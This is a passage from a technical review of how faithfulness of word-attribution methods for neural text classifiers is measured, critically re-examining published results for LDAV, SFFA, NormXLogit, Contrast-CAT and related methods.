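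The summary number is the area between the random curve and the method's curve, divided by the area between the random curve and the accuracy with everything masked. Zero means the method does no better than random masking. Suppose random masking gives accuracies of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50 at 0%, 50% and 100% masked, and masking by score gives 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50. The two areas are 0.10 and 0.25, so the result is 0.4.

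Masking words by their scores can leak the label to the retrained classifier. The scores are computed for the correct label, and "bad" supports that label in negative reviews. The test therefore masks "bad" in negative reviews but may leave it in positive ones, and the classifier can learn to treat it as a sign of a positive review. In one experiment, accuracy rose slightly at 60% masking. Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

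A more serious limitation is that ROAR tests a new classifier in every round. It therefore evaluates an attribution method for a type of network and a dataset, and the classifier somebody wanted to explain may behave differently.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid this by training the classifier on masked texts. They leave half of each training batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in each text of the other half. The classifier can then handle masked texts during the test without retraining.

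Masking by score might still produce texts that random masking rarely does, such as a review with every opinion word missing. Madsen and colleagues check for this by statistically comparing the network's internal activations with those for randomly masked validation texts, though such a test can't prove that there is no difference. They then mask the text in steps, recomputing the scores each time, and count a method as faithful only if the network's performance falls below that for random masking. They did this with RoBERTa on 16 datasets. Anyone who has already deployed a classifier trained without masks would have to retrain it to use the test.

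### AOPC values from different models

Edin and colleagues use two linear models to show that AOPC can differ even when the explanations of both models are perfect. Each model adds up four inputs, all equal to 1, with different weights.

| Weights | Comprehensiveness of the correct ranking | Lowest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

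These values are averages over all four removal steps, so comprehensiveness here is an AOPC value. The second model scores higher because it relies mainly on one input, so removing that input first produces most of the fall at once. Interactions between inputs also affect the best possible value. With the same weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two pairs of inputs, it is 0.60 if either input of a pair is enough and 0.925 if both are needed.

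Real classifiers differ just as much in the highest AOPC they can reach. On short Yelp reviews, the maximum was about 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on IMDB and about 0.8 for a BERT classifier trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the RoBERTa classifier but poor for the BERT classifier. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared AOPC across models despite this difference.

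Their solution is to rescale each score by the limits for that model and text:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}.$$

The equation in the paper subtracts the highest value in the numerator, but the algorithm uses the version above. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of removal, which is feasible only for texts of about a dozen tokens. An approximate search that keeps the five best partial orders at each step took about a minute for a 100-token text on a data-centre GPU. For the AG News classifier, the search had to keep 1,000 partial orders instead of five.

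Normalising AOPC changed the ranking of models considerably but mostly preserved the ranking of methods within one model, so plain AOPC is usually good enough for judging which method best explains a given classifier. Normalising doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar texts, because the search for the highest value can select them.

Edin and colleagues suspect that the switching point has the same flaw, since a model that relies on fewer words needs fewer deletions to change its prediction. If so, the flaw affects the ablation of LDAV's loss, because the three networks compared there may have relied on different numbers of words.

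### Raising the score without changing the explanation

Hsia and colleagues built a wrapper that raises a classifier's deletion scores without improving its explanations. They trained a separate BERT model to recognise whether an input is an original text, only the highlighted words, or the text without them. Original texts go to the classifier as usual. When the highlighted words are missing, the wrapper sets the probability of the predicted class to 0, and when the input contains only highlighted words, it sets the probability to 1. If removing the highlighted words from a review would have lowered the probability from 0.7 to 0.4, the wrapper raises comprehensiveness, which measures that drop, from 0.3 to 0.7.

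On a set of film reviews, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 when the explanation was attention weights. When the explanation was randomly chosen words, it raised comprehensiveness from 0.01 to 0.65, which is higher than any of the real methods scored without the wrapper. The wrapper did not change the predictions on ordinary reviews.

Such a wrapper would have to be built deliberately, but it shows that the score depends partly on how the classifier treats texts with gaps, which any change to the training can affect. LDAV's loss uses no masked texts, so it doesn't directly train the network to pass a deletion test, but it could still make the network more sensitive to missing words as a side effect.

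A method can also optimise its explanations for the test. Occlusion ranks tokens by how much removing each one lowers the output, which is what comprehensiveness measures when one token is removed. Hase and colleagues tried random sets of words, kept whichever scored best, and beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, with both methods limited to about 1,000 runs. This search finds sets that score well on the test but doesn't otherwise explain how the classifier works.

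### Equal predictions, different explanations

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of the layers on top of a pretrained encoder. The two classifiers agreed on the vast majority of labels. For texts where they agreed, the researchers listed the quarter of tokens with the highest attribution scores for each classifier, then divided the number of tokens in both lists by the number in either. They also compared a trained classifier with a copy whose top layers they had reset to random values. The table shows averages over four datasets and four encoders.

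| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained classifier and reset copy |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

Two classifiers that give the same labels on a test set may rely on different words, and a faithful method should then highlight different words for each. Zafar and colleagues, however, treat differences in attributions between trained classifiers as a failure of the methods. They refer to implementation invariance, which Sarpong and Commey define as the requirement that functionally equivalent models receive identical attributions.

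The comparison with the reset copy is more worrying for saliency. Its top tokens for the first classifier overlapped as much with those for the copy, whose top layers are random, as with those for a second trained classifier. Saliency's top tokens therefore seem to depend little on what the top layers learned. The reset copy has an advantage because it keeps the first classifier's encoder, whereas the second classifier's encoder may have changed during training. Despite this advantage, SHAP's overlap fell by more than half.

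Every method also produced better switching points than random scores did when applied to the reset copies. Zafar and colleagues present this as another failure, but a network with random top layers still responds more to some words than to others, and a faithful method should find those words. This is a good reason to report a baseline for such a network, since a method can beat random scores even when the classifier hasn't learned the task.

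LDAV violates implementation invariance even in the strict sense, because lengthening the class vectors can change how the tokens rank by Euclidean distance without changing any prediction.

### Planted cues

If researchers decide in advance what a classifier will rely on, they can check whether a method finds it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, add made-up tokens to copies of real texts and let these tokens determine the label. Call two of them A and B. They use three kinds of cue:

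- **Single token:** A means negative and B means positive.
- **Token in context:** A and B have these meanings only if a third made-up token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** A before B means negative, and B before A means positive.

The altered copies enlarge the training data by 20%. For cues with several tokens, some ordinary texts also receive one of the tokens but keep their original label, so that a made-up token alone isn't enough to predict the label.

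Bastings and colleagues then check that the classifier uses the cue. On a test set where the cue sets every label, the classifier should be almost always right, and one trained on the original data should be right half the time. The first reached at least 99.7% accuracy and the second 50%. Attribution methods are then measured by their precision and by how far down the ranking a reader must go to see every cue token. If a method ranks A first and B ninth, only one of the two cue tokens is in its top two, so its precision is 0.5, and the reader must go down to rank 9 to see both.

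Planting cues avoids the problems of deletion, but Madsen and colleagues object that a method may find planted cues and still fail on natural texts, where the model may behave quite differently. Eshuijs and colleagues call such cues extreme cases. They used actors' names, which are more natural, and varied how often a name occurs and how reliably it goes with one label. When names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the classifier misclassified every review containing a name associated with the opposite label. Even a name that appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and matched its label only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by four points on reviews that contradicted it. The correct answer is less certain with these more natural cues, because a name that influences the prediction for some reviews doesn't decide it for all of them. One could limit the test to reviews whose predicted label changes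 when the name is changed.

A single-token cue would be too easy a test for LDAV because its alignment term would pull the token towards a class vector even if the upper layers did not use it. The ordered pair would be a harder test. A and B occur equally often in both classes, so the pulls towards the two classes should largely cancel, as they do for "and". LDAV would then probably give both tokens middling scores, even though their order alone determines the label.

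### Mosaics of sentences

*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) uses natural sentences instead of made-up tokens. It joins two or four correctly classified texts into one mosaic in random order, half from a target class and half from other classes. The attribution method is then applied to the target class. Positive scores should fall on the sentences from that class and negative scores on the rest.

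The TextFocus score is the share of the total attribution that has the expected sign:

$$\frac{TP + TN}{TP + TN + FP + FN}.$$

$TP$ and $FN$ are the positive and negative scores in the target sentences, and $FP$ and $TN$ are those in the others. All four are absolute values, although the published definitions omit this, and each sentence's scores are divided by its length. If the target sentences have 0.6 positive and 0.1 negative attribution, and the others have 0.1 positive and 0.2 negative, the score is 0.8.

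As a check, Mariotti and colleagues applied integrated gradients to an untrained classifier and got an average of 0.51, about chance level, compared with 0.91 for the trained one. They also repeated one sentence several times in a mosaic and found that its tokens kept nearly the same ranking in each position.

The main assumption is that all the evidence for a class lies in the sentences with that label. A favourable review can contain criticism, and a method that correctly marks it loses points. Mosaics also differ from the single-verdict reviews the classifier was trained on. The score only measures whether the attribution falls in the right sentence, so highlighting "the" in a negative sentence counts as much as highlighting "dreadful".

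A distance-based method could also do well on mosaics just by marking words that are typical of each class, as LDAV tends to do. Even a table of word frequencies per label would probably beat chance, so a high TextFocus score would be weak evidence that LDAV is faithful.

### When the same training shapes the classifier and its explanation

LDAV's training changes the classifier that its scores are meant to explain. If LDAV does better on a deletion test, either the distance score is a better explanation or the training produced a network suited to that score.

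Babiker and colleagues don't say whether they ran the competing methods on the network trained with class vectors or on an ordinary one. If they used an ordinary one, they compared methods across different models, which Edin and colleagues show to be unreliable. If they used the same network for all methods, the comparison is fair for that network but doesn't show how the methods would compare on an ordinary classifier.

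Running every method on both networks would show what the training contributed. The switching points below are invented.

| Method | Ordinary network | Network trained with class vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Distance score | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The two methods are almost equal on the same network, so most of the improvement from 0.25 to 0.11 comes from the network. Comparing only those two numbers would make the distance score look more than twice as good. This could easily happen if the alignment term makes each word's embedding point clearly towards a class, because the upper layers could do little more than add up the words, and most methods agree on such a classifier. If integrated gradients instead stayed at 0.25 on both networks, the training would have helped the distance score specifically.

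An ordinary network has no trained class vectors, but they can be obtained by freezing the finished network and training only the vectors, or by averaging the embeddings of all texts with the same predicted label. The comparison should also include several training runs of each network, and random scores on both to show whether one network is more fragile than the other. Comparisons between the columns need normalised scores.

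A classifier that is easier to explain may well be worth having, provided it is as accurate. But the ease of explanation would be an advantage of the classifier, and users might get it with any attribution method. Hase and colleagues warn against preferring models because they are "more easily explained" if the difference comes from how the models handle unfamiliar inputs.

Planted cues can test whether the distance score reflects the network's use of a token or only the token's co-occurrence with a label. The ordered pair tests whether the score detects tokens that the network uses even though they favour neither class. To test whether the score is also high for a token the network doesn't use, one could plant a decoy that always occurs with one label, include it in the average embedding that the alignment term uses, and hide it from the upper layers by blocking attention to it and leaving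 it out of the pooling. The network then can't use the decoy to classify a text, so a faithful score should be low. LDAV's training would still pull the decoy towards the class vector, so it would probably rank near the top.

A retraining test would remove the advantage of a specially shaped network. For each method, one would mask the top-scoring tokens and train an ordinary classifier, without class vectors, on the remaining text. The recursive version would also need a second network, with class vectors, in every round to recompute the LDAV scores. However, removing words typical of a class lowers the accuracy of almost any retrained classifier, whatever the original network relied on. LDAV could therefore pass the retraining test and still fail the decoy test.

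## Results for classifiers trained with class vectors

Babiker and colleagues tested LDAV in 2022 on small networks trained from scratch, a bidirectional LSTM and a Transformer with vectors of 128 numbers. They compared it with seven other methods and averaged the results over five runs. The main tables cover only half of the combinations of network and dataset: the Transformer on IMDB and the consumer complaints, and the LSTM on AG News and DBpedia.

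All the published tests of LDAV, DISK-CSV and SFFA seem to come from Babiker's own group.

### LDAV against seven other methods

The first table gives switching points, the share of words deleted before the label changes. Lower is better.

| Method | IMDB | Complaints | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDAV | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
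| SHAP | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| LIME | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Gradient times input | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| ε-LRP | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Saliency | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

LDAV ranks first on all four datasets, but its lead is large only on IMDB, where it amounts to about three tokens in a 50-token review. On AG News, where stories have at most 20 tokens, LDAV leads integrated gradients and SHAP by a fifth of a token. On the other two datasets, its lead is about one token or less.

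Babiker and colleagues don't report how much the switching points vary between runs. LDAV's switching point on IMDB is 11% in their main table but 9% in their appendix. If the two figures come from different training runs, the difference between runs is at least as large as LDAV's lead on three of the four datasets. With cosine instead of Euclidean distance, the figure in the appendix is 15%, which would put LDAV only just ahead of integrated gradients.

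Gradient times input and ε-LRP have identical values throughout, so LDAV beat six different methods, not seven. Identical values are normal for a network with only ReLU activations, but not for an LSTM. The software probably didn't apply the ε-LRP rule inside the LSTM and so returned gradient times input. Babiker notes in his thesis that the two also matched in a test of an earlier method on another LSTM.

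Saliency probably does badly because it ignores signs, so some of the words deleted first count against the predicted class, and deleting them strengthens the prediction. The table has no row for random deletion, so it doesn't show whether saliency did better than chance.

The second table shows comprehensiveness in its AOPC form, where higher is better.

| Method | IMDB | Complaints | AG News | DBpedia |
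|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDAV | 0.151 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| SHAP | 0.146 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.122 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| LIME | 0.113 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.028 |
| Gradient times input, ε-LRP | 0.081 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| Occlusion | 0.065 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Saliency | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Babiker and colleagues write that LDAV achieved the highest scores, but LIME did better on DBpedia. LIME is missing from their log-odds plots for these four datasets, although it appears in the degradation score plots.

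On IMDB, SHAP almost matches LDAV in comprehensiveness, although it needed more than twice as many deletions to change the label. These results can both be right, because a few reviews that need very many deletions would raise SHAP's average switching point without much effect on its comprehensiveness. But the size of LDAV's lead and which method comes second depend on the measure.

They leave out sufficiency for lack of space. Babiker doesn't report it for LDAV in his thesis either, where space was less of a problem. So we don't know whether the classifier would predict the same label from only the words LDAV ranks highest.

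Neither publication states which network the seven other methods explained. However, Babiker and colleagues describe the classifier as "a deep network using LDAVs" when they define comprehensiveness, which suggests that every method explained the network trained with class vectors.

### Some comprehensiveness values are too small

The two tables are hard to reconcile on AG News. If labels change after an average of 12% of the words are deleted, at most three in ten stories can need 40% or more deleted, so at least seven in ten must have changed label by the time 40% of the words are gone. Repeating this calculation for the other four amounts of deletion behind the AOPC value (15%, 21%, 28% and 34%) and averaging all five results shows that, on average, at least half the stories must have changed label.

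Once the label has changed, the probability of the original class can't be above 0.5. If the classifier was initially 90% confident, the AOPC should be at least 0.15, even if the probability rose to 1 for all the other stories. This assumes that a changed label stays changed and that stories whose label never changes count as 100% in the average. The published value is 0.018. The consumer complaints have the same problem. At least 60% of them should have changed label on average, but the AOPC is only 0.011.

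The SFFA chapter of the thesis also suggests an error. It reports a score of 0.483 for integrated gradients on AG News with a bidirectional LSTM, almost 35 times the 0.014 in the LDAV table. The later test deleted more words, between 25% and 65%, but this can't explain such a large difference.

The program may have divided the LDAV values by the wrong number. If it did so for every method, the rankings would still be correct, but the sizes of the differences would mean little.

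### Sentence pairs and RoBERTa

LDAV's largest lead in comprehensiveness was on SNLI, where it scored 0.34 and the next best method, SHAP, scored 0.19. Integrated gradients scored 0.136; gradient times input, ε-LRP and occlusion each scored 0.13; saliency scored 0.09; and LIME scored 0.02.

This is surprising, because distance scores seem poorly suited to a relation between two sentences. The choice of network may have helped. Babiker and colleagues used a decomposable attention network, which matches words across the two sentences, compares each match and adds up the results. In its basic form it ignores word order, so a score from static embeddings leaves out less of what the network uses than it would with an LSTM.

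The test may also have favoured LDAV. According to the table's caption, the test evaluates the words that each method identified as positive evidence. If the program deleted only words with positive scores, it would have run out of words to delete before reaching 35% for any method that gave few positive scores. LDAV's standardised scores always include some positive ones, typically for about half the words, so the program could nearly always delete the full 35%.

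For RoBERTa, LDAV was compared only with random deletion. Its comprehensiveness was 0.047 on IMDB and 0.036 on AG News, against 0.011 and 0.021 for random words. This shows that the scores carry some information about a pretrained model, but most attribution methods would probably also beat random deletion. In the SFFA experiments, a sampling-free approximation of Shapley values scored 0.192 on IMDB with RoBERTa, about four times LDAV's score, though the networks and the amounts of deletion were different.

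### The loss terms

In the ablation of LDAV's loss, the switching point was 0.23 with all terms, 0.63 without $L_2$ and 0.66 without $L_3$. Babiker and colleagues don't name the dataset, but the closest match in the main table is DBpedia, where LDAV's switching point was 0.24.

The result without the $L_2$ term is little evidence of how good that term is, because without it nothing connects the class vectors to any text and their directions are arbitrary. The 0.63 is therefore roughly what one gets by measuring distances to arbitrary vectors. If the dataset was DBpedia, saliency did no better, at 0.64.

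A more useful comparison would replace $L_2$ with a simpler way of getting class vectors, such as averaging the embeddings of all texts with the same predicted label.

### Runtimes

LDAV's speed is its clearest advantage, but the published runtimes exaggerate it.

| Method | LSTM, DBpedia (seconds) | Transformer, IMDB (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 881.4 | 976.6 |
| Occlusion | 191.4 | 252.7 |
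| Integrated gradients | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| Saliency | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Gradient times input | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| ε-LRP | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| LIME | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| LDAV | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

The caption describes these as times per input, but the LDAV paper's text refers to the average runtime of 500 samples. The caption can't be right for SHAP, because at 977 seconds per review, explaining IMDB's 25,000 test reviews once would take more than nine months.

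The times listed for LIME and LDAV can't be totals for 500 texts. To explain one review, LIME normally runs the classifier on 5,000 altered texts, while occlusion needs only 51 runs if the review has 50 tokens, yet the table lists LIME as over 600 times faster than occlusion. If LDAV's time were a total, it would have to classify and explain each review in less than a millionth of a second.

The times for LIME and LDAV are most plausibly per review, and the others are totals for 500 reviews. If so, LIME would take about 0.4 seconds per review, occlusion about 0.5 seconds, saliency 3.4 milliseconds and LDAV 0.2 milliseconds. LDAV would then be 17 times as fast as saliency rather than 8,500 times.

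Even a factor of 17 seems high, because both methods have to run the network once to get the prediction, and saliency adds just one backward pass. LDAV may have processed many texts at once, or its time may not include the prediction. Either way, the speedup requires training that takes about five times as long as usual.

### DISK-CSV against LIME and random deletion

The explanations in the DISK-CSV tests are for the small nearest-vector classifier, not the network it came from. Babiker and colleagues tested classifiers trained with three networks (a Transformer, a simplified recurrent network and a hierarchical attention network) on four datasets. They deleted words in order of their cosine with the class vector and measured how much the predictions changed. They then repeated the test with probabilities computed from the cosine distances.

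Cosine scores beat LIME, which used about 5,000 altered texts per explanation, and both beat random deletion. Babiker and colleagues tested no gradient methods.

With two classes, this classifier's label depends on the sign of a sum with one term per token, so deleting the tokens with the largest terms first changes the label with the fewest possible deletions. This optimum is a much better standard than LIME for evaluating the cosine ranking, and a comparison on IMDB and the health-line data would have shown how close the ranking comes to it.

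It is also odd that LIME did clearly worse. The classifier is close to linear in which words are present, so a linear model fitted to 5,000 altered texts should come fairly close to the best order. The result may be due as much to how the researchers set up LIME as to the quality of the cosine scores.

They also counted how many of the ten highest-scored words appeared in a published list of opinion words, over 1,000 film reviews.

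| Words found | Cosine scores | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 597 | 423 | 286 |
| Negative | 382 | 353 | 236 |

The cosine scores picked out 41% more positive words than LIME but only 8% more negative ones. If the counts include every occurrence, the top ten words in each review included about one opinion word on average, compared with half a word for random selection.

The counts measure plausibility, because a list of opinion words shows what people expect a sentiment classifier to use. Babiker and colleagues take them as evidence that their method is better at finding the words that lead to correct classification. But the training also turns words typical of positive reviews towards the positive vector, which would raise the counts whether or not those words determined the label.

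### The contrastive scores

Babiker evaluated the contrastive extension of LDAV on AG News. For a story classified as $p$, he deleted the words that best distinguished $p$ from another class $q$ until the label changed. The probability of $q$ rose in all twelve combinations of $p$ and $q$. For example, the probability of business rose from 0.13 to 0.52 in stories classified as science and technology.

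Some increase is inevitable, because the deletions continue until another class wins. In explanations of why a story was science and not sport, the average probability of sport reached only 0.12. With four classes, the winning class needs a probability of at least 0.25, so deleting the words that supported science must have switched most of these stories to a class other than sport.

A second test compared contrastive and ordinary scores by deleting the words each ranked highest and measuring how much the probability of $q$ rose. The contrastive scores did better in all six pairs of classes that Babiker lists, but in four of them the difference in AOPC was 0.003 or less. The largest difference was for science stories contrasted with world news, where the contrastive scores reached 0.341 and the ordinary scores 0.304.

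The table for a retrained model contains an impossible result. In it, the probability of sport falls by 0.8 for stories classified as world news, but a class the model didn't predict can't have started with a probability above 0.5. The columns are probably in the wrong order, since the probability of the predicted class is the one that should fall.

### SFFA

SFFA has the strongest results of the three methods. Babiker tested it on a bidirectional LSTM, a convolutional network (CNN) and RoBERTa, and averaged two runs. The comparison included L-Shapley, which saves time by estimating a word's Shapley value from nearby words only. The table shows comprehensiveness as AOPC.

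| Network and dataset | SFFA | Integrated gradients | LIME | L-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDB | 0.643 | 0.423 | 0.459 | 0.414 |
| LSTM, Yelp | 0.631 | 0.402 | 0.439 | 0.406 |
| LSTM, AG News | 0.721 | 0.483 | 0.291 | 0.295 |
| CNN, IMDB | 0.476 | 0.408 | 0.375 | 0.438 |
| CNN, Yelp | 0.513 | 0.472 | 0.207 | 0.468 |
| CNN, AG News | 0.684 | 0.351 | 0.275 | 0.212 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 0.506 | – | – | 0.192 |
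| RoBERTa, Yelp | 0.497 | – | – | 0.204 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 0.535 | – | – | 0.128 |

SFFA performs best in every row, often by a wide margin, though its lead is small for the CNN on the two review datasets. C-Shapley, a variant that uses only unbroken phrases around the word, scored below L-Shapley every time.

Babiker left out integrated gradients and LIME for RoBERTa because they were difficult to implement. The model has 82.7 million parameters, which matches the smaller DistilRoBERTa rather than the standard RoBERTa, which has about 125 million.

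The thesis reports sufficiency for SFFA, which had the best (lowest) score in eight of the nine combinations. The exception is the CNN on Yelp, where SFFA scored −0.138 and integrated gradients scored −0.141. C-Shapley's −0.32 in the same row may be a misprint for −0.132, since it is far from every other value. A negative score means the top words alone made the classifier more confident than the whole text.

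As with LDAV, it is unclear which network the competing methods explained. This matters more for SFFA because its alignment term has a large weight. Babiker masked the five highest-scored tokens in texts classified by the CNN and found that the log-odds score improved as $\lambda$ shrank and the alignment term gained weight. He interprets this as a gain in faithfulness, but he didn't run another method on the same networks. If integrated gradients had improved equally, the change would have come from the network rather than the distance score.

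SFFA also scores phrases, and Babiker compared these scores with those of HEDGE, a post-hoc method that splits a text where the parts interact least. Babiker moved the words of each method's most important phrases to random positions and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell. It fell more with SFFA's phrases for all three networks on all three datasets. For the CNN on IMDB, for example, it fell by 0.129 with SFFA and 0.092 with HEDGE.

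This test could favour SFFA if HEDGE was used to explain an ordinary network. A network trained with SFFA takes embeddings that change with a word's position, so moving any word changes its input more than it would change an ordinary network's. The fall might then be larger for SFFA even when the words don't interact.

Ten computing science students saw the most important phrase that SFFA or HEDGE had found in each of 100 reviews and guessed the sentiment. Their guesses matched the model's prediction 81% of the time with SFFA and 51% with HEDGE. Babiker uses this phrase to represent each method's explanation and notes that it is not the full sentence. But according to the caption under the picture of the form, the students also received the review. If so, they could have worked out the sentiment without the phrase.

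SFFA's exact figure, 0.8136, is also impossible if all ten students rated all 100 reviews and every answer counted equally, because 1,000 answers can only give a multiple of 0.001. Some answers must be missing or weighted differently. Even with complete data, the study would measure how well a phrase conveys the predicted sentiment to a reader, and a phrase can do that without having influenced the classifier.

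Babiker designed SFFA to fix LDAV's weaknesses but never compares the two. For a classifier that is already trained, he recommends distilling it into an interpretable model if possible, then trying integrated gradients, then Shapley values, and finally other model-agnostic methods. He bases this order on personal experience, and his own results only partly support it, since LIME beat both integrated gradients and L-Shapley for the LSTM on IMDB and Yelp.

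## Results for unmodified classifiers

Researchers can apply all post-hoc methods to the same trained classifier, so no method can score better because its classifier was trained to be easier to explain. Comparisons can still mislead if researchers set up a competing method badly, and several of the published tables show signs of this.

### NormXLogit on three models

NormXLogit multiplies each token's own logit by the norm of its embedding. Abbasi and colleagues tested it on BERT, DeBERTa and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They removed between 10% and 90% of the tokens, highest scores first, and averaged the drop in the predicted class's probability. The table shows this average, the AOPC form of comprehensiveness, for which higher is better.

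| Method | SST-2, Llama 2 | SST-2, DeBERTa | SST-2, BERT | MultiNLI, Llama 2 | MultiNLI, DeBERTa | MultiNLI, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormXLogit | 0.341 | 0.386 | 0.423 | 0.519 | 0.566 | 0.556 |
| LogAt | 0.341 | 0.377 | 0.364 | 0.518 | 0.548 | 0.566 |
| Embedding length alone | 0.299 | 0.360 | 0.311 | 0.420 | 0.473 | 0.393 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.220 | 0.346 | 0.367 | 0.448 | 0.571 | 0.466 |
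| Gradient times input | 0.236 | 0.345 | 0.339 | 0.442 | 0.565 | 0.456 |
| Saliency | 0.216 | 0.320 | 0.331 | 0.364 | 0.535 | 0.460 |
| DecompX | – | – | 0.574 | – | – | 0.585 |
| Random order | 0.256 | 0.266 | 0.245 | 0.421 | 0.445 | 0.361 |

The task in a third dataset, QNLI, is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. NormXLogit beat all three gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception was MultiNLI with DeBERTa, where integrated gradients did slightly better. DecompX, which follows each token's contribution through the layers, ran only on BERT, where it beat NormXLogit on all three datasets.

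On SST-2 with Llama 2, all three gradient methods did worse than random order, so the tokens they ranked highest mattered less to the classifier than randomly chosen tokens. Beating them is therefore weak evidence that a method works, and NormXLogit's lead of 0.085 over random order is a better measure of its success here than its lead of 0.121 over integrated gradients.

The gradient methods probably did no better than random order on Llama 2 because of something specific to that model, perhaps large gradients on tokens that carry little evidence, such as punctuation. Abbasi and colleagues put these methods at a clear disadvantage by summing absolute values, which ranks tokens that count against the predicted class as high as tokens that support it, whereas NormXLogit keeps the sign. But they did the same on BERT and DeBERTa, where the gradient methods beat random order. They also used only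 25 steps for integrated gradients on Llama 2, instead of 50, but the other two gradient methods take no steps and did no better than random either. Saliency also fell below random order on MultiNLI with Llama 2. Their preprint gave 0.419 for that result, the only value in the table that later changed.

Embedding length alone did surprisingly well on SST-2, where it beat integrated gradients on both Llama 2 and DeBERTa. Because length gives a word the same score whichever class the model predicts, this result suggests that removing rare words affects a sentiment classifier's output whether or not those words were the reason for its prediction. With Llama 2, length did no better than random order on the other two datasets. Multiplying LogAt by length raised the score in six of the nine combinations and lowered it in two.

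The result almost exactly reverses on sufficiency, which keeps only the highest-scored tokens. The best gradient method beat NormXLogit in eight of the nine combinations, all except SST-2 with Llama 2. On MultiNLI with BERT, the predicted class lost 0.221 of its probability with integrated gradients, 0.362 with random tokens and 0.381 with NormXLogit. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that NormXLogit finds words that matter through their context, so removing them greatly weakens the prediction, but keeping only those words doesn't preserve it. That may be part of the reason, but a ranking can do well on both measures, as DecompX came first on both on all three datasets.

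For sentence pairs, a simpler possibility is that the ranking puts one sentence's tokens first. Such a ranking would do well on comprehensiveness and badly on sufficiency, because removing that sentence and keeping only that sentence both destroy the relation between the two.

The results on STS-B, where the model predicts how similar two sentences are, fit this explanation. A token's LogAt score on this task is the distance between its own output and the model's prediction. Llama 2 computes the outputs for the first sentence without using the second, so those outputs are probably the furthest from the prediction and get the highest scores. Removing the highest-scored tokens lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings to 0.167 on average, compared with 0.283 for removing random tokens. Keeping only the highest-scored tokens gave a correlation of 0.123, compared with 0.347 for keeping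 random tokens. This scoring pattern could also explain why the formula passed the deletion test even though it seems to rank tokens backwards.

### Contrast-CAT and a ranking that works backwards

Han and colleagues compared Contrast-CAT, which subtracts the activations of texts from other classes, with eleven other methods on BERT. They didn't include integrated gradients, LIME or SHAP. They removed 10% to 90% of the tokens, once starting with the highest-scored and once with the lowest-scored. Removing the lowest-scored tokens first should change the prediction as little as possible.

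The table shows results averaged over Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. TIS masks groups of tokens that it chooses by clustering the classifier's activations, and AttCAT multiplies activations by their gradients and by attention weights.

| Method | Highest scores removed first (higher is better) | Lowest scores removed first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast-CAT | 0.696 | 0.075 |
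| TIS | 0.534 | 0.143 |
| AttCAT | 0.526 | 0.116 |
| Attention times its gradient | 0.071 | 0.689 |

Contrast-CAT also ranked highest on DistilBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Llama 2 when the highest-scored tokens were removed first. On SST-2 with Llama 2, for example, it scored 0.622, compared with 0.395 for AttCAT.

Most of this lead comes from a selection step, in which Contrast-CAT tests 30 candidate sets of scores by deletion and keeps the best. Without that step, its average on BERT falls from 0.696 to 0.556, and its lead over TIS shrinks from 0.162 to 0.022. A stricter selection also raised the score on every dataset. The selection and the evaluation are both deletion tests, so the selection favors scores that do well in the evaluation. The contrast between activations seems to have brought only a small improvement over earlier methods.

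Attention times its gradient, in the last row of the table, has the worst scores, but removing its lowest-scored tokens first damages the prediction almost as much as removing Contrast-CAT's highest-scored tokens first. The most likely explanation is a sign error in the program that computed it. Reversing a ranking swaps the two columns, so the reversed method would score 0.689 and 0.071, practically level with Contrast-CAT, and it needs only one backward pass and no deletion tests. On AG News, the reversed ranking would score 0.379, behind Contrast-CAT at 0.434 but ahead of TIS at 0.354.

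### Agreement with LIME and with human readers

PLEX learns to predict LIME or SHAP scores from a classifier's final vectors. Rahulamathavan and colleagues removed each method's top one to four words and measured the classifier's accuracy on four tasks. Accuracy fell about as much with PLEX as with LIME and SHAP, and somewhat more for the emotions anger and surprise. These two larger falls show that the fall with LIME and SHAP isn't a bound, although the researchers describe it as one because those methods are designed to find the most influential words. The test has no random baseline, so it doesn't show how much accuracy would fall after removing four random words from a tweet.

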